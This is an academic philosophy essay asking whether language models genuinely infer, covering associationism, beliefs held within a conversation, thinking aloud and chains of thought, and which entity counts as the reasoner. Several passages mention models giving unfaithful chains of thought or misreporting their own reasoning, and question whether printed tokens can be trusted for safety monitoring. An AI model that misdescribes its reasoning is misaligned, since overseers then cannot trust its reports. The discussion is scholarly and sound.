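Several accounts of inference agree that a mistaken inference is still an inference. Someone can take a premise to support a conclusion when it doesn't, just as someone can see a straight stick as bent and still be seeing it. A mind could have a bad rule built into it, such as a rule for inferring *p* from *if p then q* and *q*. Buckner's lioness could misjudge the depth of the sand and get kicked in the head, but she would still have made an inference.

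All this seems right, but Stoljar and Zhang could accept it. They can agree that any irrational system thinks but deny that anything could be irrational all the time. Just as there can be forged banknotes only because there are real ones, it may make sense to call something a bad inference only in a creature that makes some good ones. Wright thought something similar about acting on one's beliefs and desires. So the argument doesn't refute Stoljar and Zhang's claim about thinkers, though their claim about models remains open to doubt.

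### The argument that models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues hold that if models think, they probably think only by association. They ask what kind of transitions would link a model's mental states if it had any, and do not claim that it does.

They take an example from Mandelbaum. Someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and is sick. Afterwards, the smell makes him feel ill, even if he learns that somebody had poisoned that particular fish. Knowing that lutefisk was not to blame does not break the association, but there are two things that can. Extinction is repeated experience of one thing without the other, as when a dog hears a bell many times and gets no food. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the response, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. A reason, by contrast, can change an inference. Their argument is this:

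1. If extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a mental transition, and giving reasons cannot, then the transition is probably associative.
2. Extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change a model's transitions.
3. So a model's transitions are probably associative.

They defend the claim about models by considering four ways to change what a model does:

- **More training on text.** They imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which always follows "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on the whole of Wikipedia would gradually break this link, which is extinction.
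- **Training on human ratings.** If a model tells users "that's a stupid question", raters give it low scores until it stops. They call this counterconditioning.
- **Changing settings.** The "temperature" setting controls how random the choice of tokens is. Changing it is not direct in their sense, any more than implanting electrodes that made you think of food whenever you did maths.
- **Chatting.** They consider this the hardest case.

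Chatting is a hard case because a model can learn from its prompt. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, it can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this is probably learning and that it doesn't look much like association. But they deny that a prompt can change a model's transitions by giving it reasons. A reason guides someone only if they believe it. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. On their view, then, nothing a user writes can become one of the model's beliefs or a reason that guides it.

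They also consider whether a prompt could guide a model rationally by directing its attention. Following Siegel, they reply that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. So we would have to know whether models infer before we could use their attention as evidence of inference.

### Beliefs that last as long as a conversation

The claim that a new belief requires new weights is the weakest part of this argument. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for the idea that weights store beliefs, but he says this only of dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He places occurrent attitudes, such as a judgment someone is making now, in a network's activations, which change with every prompt. A model could therefore read a user's statement that "Baltimore is not in Texas" and judge it true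 without any change to its weights.

Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count active judgments as thoughts. They say that to act for a reason, a person must stand in a relation to it that is at least as strong as belief, but an active judgment is not obviously weaker than a stored belief. A person with severe amnesia who hears that a shop is closed and immediately decides to go elsewhere has acted for a reason, even if she will forget it in a minute.

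A conversation might also give a model a temporary dispositional belief. Everything a user has written stays in the model's context window, the text it can take into account, until the conversation ends or outgrows the window. If the model uses a sentence from that text whenever it is relevant, the sentence functions much like a person's belief.

Suppose a user tells a model that yellow bananas were a hoax and real ones are red, then asks what colour a banana is. A capable model would probably answer "red" after reading that one sentence, with no repeated trials, which is how Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect an inference to behave. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the old link between bananas and yellow is unchanged, and that the model is only starting from a different input. But people do the same. If Dina hears about the hoax, she keeps her rules of inference and reasons from new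 premises, so a test that rules out inference in the model for this reason would also rule it out in her.

Dina and the model differ once the conversation ends. Dina would remember the hoax, whereas the model would treat bananas as yellow again in a new conversation. This difference matters if reasoning means revising one's lasting beliefs, as it did for Harman, but it matters less to whether the model's step to "red" was an inference when the model took it.

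Researchers can also change a stored fact by editing the weights. Chalmers describes work by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like inference from a new belief. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower", which looks more like the result of a one-way association. Gottlieb and colleagues leave model editing aside for lack of space, though they suspect it would fit their analysis.

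They do not discuss chains of thought either, although there the model supplies its own premises. In Bogdan and colleagues' binary digits example, a model gave up its first answer after printing a calculation that contradicted it, although its weights never changed. One could still call this association, with the conflicting numbers merely triggering words about checking. Researchers could test this by seeing whether the model also changes its answer when the numbers conflict but the new calculation is plainly irrelevant.

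Models do follow bad reasons, as when Cox and colleagues gave them misleading chains of reasoning. But someone persuaded by a bad argument has still made an inference, and being given a single misleading chain is nothing like extinction.

On some accounts, models could infer even if they only associate. Buckner, for example, rejects a sharp division between the two and treats inference as a refined form of association. On his view, Gus may have inferred that 91 is not prime when the number reminded him of other multiples of 7. A model that has settled on an answer before its chain begins may likewise have already made its inference. If so, the printed steps come after the inference and are not part of it.

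### Reasoning out loud

The best case for counting a model's printed steps as inference rests on a comparison with people who think aloud. Jenkins says in *Reasoning's relation to bodily action* that most philosophers assume reasoning can cause speech and speech can affect reasoning, but speech is never part of reasoning. On the usual view, when Dina mutters "7 goes in, so it isn't prime", she makes the inference silently and then expresses it. Jenkins, following Ryle, thinks her muttering can itself be the inference.

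His argument starts by asking why she says the words. If they only express an inference she has already made, there are two possibilities:

- She says them for some further reason, such as to tell someone what she is thinking or to help herself later. But she need not have any such reason. She may simply be trying to find out whether 91 is prime.
- She says them for no reason, as people doodle during a talk. But her words have a purpose, since they are part of her attempt to answer the question.

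Neither possibility fits the ordinary case, so Jenkins concludes that people can infer *by* speaking. He adds that when someone does one thing by doing another, there is only one event. A statesman who signs a peace treaty by scribbling on a piece of paper performs one action, and so does Dina when she infers by speaking.

One objection is that she could have made the same inference silently. Jenkins replies that this shows only that inferring and speaking are different kinds of event, and one event can belong to both. For example, Brutus's stabbing of Caesar was also his killing of Caesar, even though he could have stabbed him without killing him.

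Another objection is that a person can say the same words as mere noise, so it may seem that only a silent judgment beforehand could distinguish judging aloud from making noise. Jenkins answers that the two can be fundamentally different kinds of event even if they sound alike, so no hidden cause is needed to tell them apart.

Jenkins's dilemma shows that speaking can serve the purpose of reasoning, but it is less clear that speaking is therefore an act of reasoning. A child may run her finger along a line of print in order to read it. She has no purpose beyond reading, and the movement is not idle, but moving a finger is not understanding a sentence. Defenders of the usual view can say that Dina's words help her in a similar way. Jenkins would probably answer that words have content and a moving finger does not. That is true, but his argument then depends largely on the content of the words.

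The argument applies to a model only if the model prints its steps with the aim of settling the question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero printed long chains because training had rewarded correct answers. That gives the chains a function, but it may not give the model a purpose, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood without trying to pump it. Chalmers allows a thin sense of "goal" that applies even to a thermostat set to 70 degrees. A model can have goals in that sense, but Jenkins's argument seems to need the ordinary sense, in which we can ask Dina why she said something.

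The steps would also need content. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* gives a fairly simple argument that they have none. If that is right, a model that prints "7 times 13" is closer to someone making noise than to someone making a judgment. Chalmers disagrees because he thinks language models arguably inherit meanings from the language they use. Jenkins gives no independent test for telling judgment from noise. He doesn't need one for Dina, because nobody doubts that she can judge, but he would need one for models, because whether they can judge is in dispute.

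The argument suits models better than people in one respect. Dina usually doesn't need to mutter, and on average thinking aloud barely changes how well people perform. A model working on a long serial problem has to pass on its intermediate results, and an ordinary model does this by writing them out. Its steps therefore seem more like part of the reasoning than a commentary on it.

But there is also evidence for the usual view, that an inner event comes first. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations, Brauer and colleagues found each intermediate value in the model's internal activity just before it printed the value. Perhaps the model computes the value first and the token only expresses it. Jenkins could reply that brain activity also precedes speech, and that this doesn't show Dina made her inference before she spoke. To decide between these descriptions, we would need to know whether the model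 had already accepted the value during the earlier activity, or whether that activity was only part of producing it.

### The danger of calling tokens thoughts

Chalmers considers chains of thought "at least analogous" to human thinking aloud, because the model's words feed back into its later processing. Some systems generate intermediate steps without showing them, which he says is reminiscent of inner speech. *Might text-davinci-003 have inner speech?* (Mann and Gregory, 2024) explores that possibility through conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot's answers are weak evidence of inner speech, since a model can output a description of carrying the 1 when it did not carry the 1.

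Chalmers is mainly interested in how to find out what a system believes, wants or supposes. He proposes a "thought log", a running list of these attitudes. He notes that a chain of thought is already written in sentences and, at best, could serve as such a log. But chains are often unfaithful and leave out many of the system's attitudes, and a chain written for a system that doesn't use chains reveals even less about it.

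A fuller version of the log would record reasons by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped form. These links would be better evidence of inference than the word "so" in a chain, because they could show which premises the model's answer actually depended on. They would also help someone who thinks inferring is a matter of correct interpretation. Davidson allowed an interpreter to use only a person's behaviour, and such an interpreter might well believe a model's story about carrying the 1. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts. For people this was a thought experiment, but Chalmers points out that researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about a model.

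Kambhampati and colleagues think even calling the printed tokens "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces" is dangerous, because the name implies that the tokens resemble the steps a person would take and show the model's thinking. They say this misleads people about what models are and how to use them, and leads to questionable research. Valmeekam and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on these tokens for monitoring in safety-critical areas until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens correspond to internal computations.

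This is a good reason not to assume from the name that a chain is accurate, but it gives no reason to deny that models infer. A model could make inferences in its forward passes and print a chain that misdescribed them, as people do when they misreport their own reasoning. Conversely, the divisor program's printout is entirely accurate, though the program apparently infers nothing.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) also objects to vague talk of reasoning, but proposes talking about inference instead. It argues that reasoning in language models is not meaningfully separate from inference, which it understands as model-based inference under uncertainty. This is helpful if it reminds people that a model produces "so it is not prime" by the same loop as "Good morning". But earlier steps can help to produce one of these outputs and not the other, and philosophers who ask about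 inference want to know about such differences.

### Who would be inferring

When Dina infers from its factors that 91 is not prime, the same person accepts the premise and the conclusion. With a model, it is less obvious what could accept both. The candidates include the weights, a single run, and a run together with its transcript.

Gottlieb and colleagues mostly speak of the underlying model, such as GPT-5, rather than its many instances, and they hope the choice makes no difference. But their argument about frozen weights depends on it. If the thinker is the set of weights, no conversation can change its mind, because no conversation changes the weights, whereas a thinker that consists of a run together with its transcript changes with every new sentence.

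The weights are a poor candidate for the reasoner. Inferring means *coming* to accept something, and the weights are the same after the model answers as before. They are more like the abilities and long-term memories that Dina brings to a problem. The same weights can also be used in thousands of conversations at once. In one conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed to have ruled out all solutions to a Putnam problem, and in another it classified that step as invalid. If the weights were the reasoner, they would have both drawn the inference and rejected it, but it seems more natural to say that two runs disagreed.

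A run without its transcript is not a good candidate either. Only the tokens carry information between forward passes, as Levy and colleagues noted, so without them the passes are separate. One pass could perhaps contain a short inference, since it can read "91 is 7 times 13" and output "not". But in a proof of fifty steps, no single pass would produce both the early lemmas and the conclusion.

That leaves the run together with its transcript, which lasts from the question to the answer and changes along the way. But the user writes part of the transcript, and the transcript can move between machines or even between models. Suppose one model prints the factors of 91 and a different model, given the text so far, prints "so it is not prime". That resembles Dina leaving Remy a note of the factors she found, and Remy drawing the conclusion. The final inference would be Remy's, and he would be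 relying on Dina's word for the factors. If the same model continues on another machine, the reasoner does not seem to change.

Under Burge's distinction about memory, the whole chain can be one reasoner's work if the transcript only keeps earlier results available, as memory does in a long proof. If the model instead treats the transcript at each pass as a report that might be false, it is more like a series of people who each trust a note left by the last.

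Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" is some evidence that models treat their own text differently from text others have inserted. But the experiment involved a single odd word, and it is not yet known whether models make the same distinction for a premise in the middle of a long argument.
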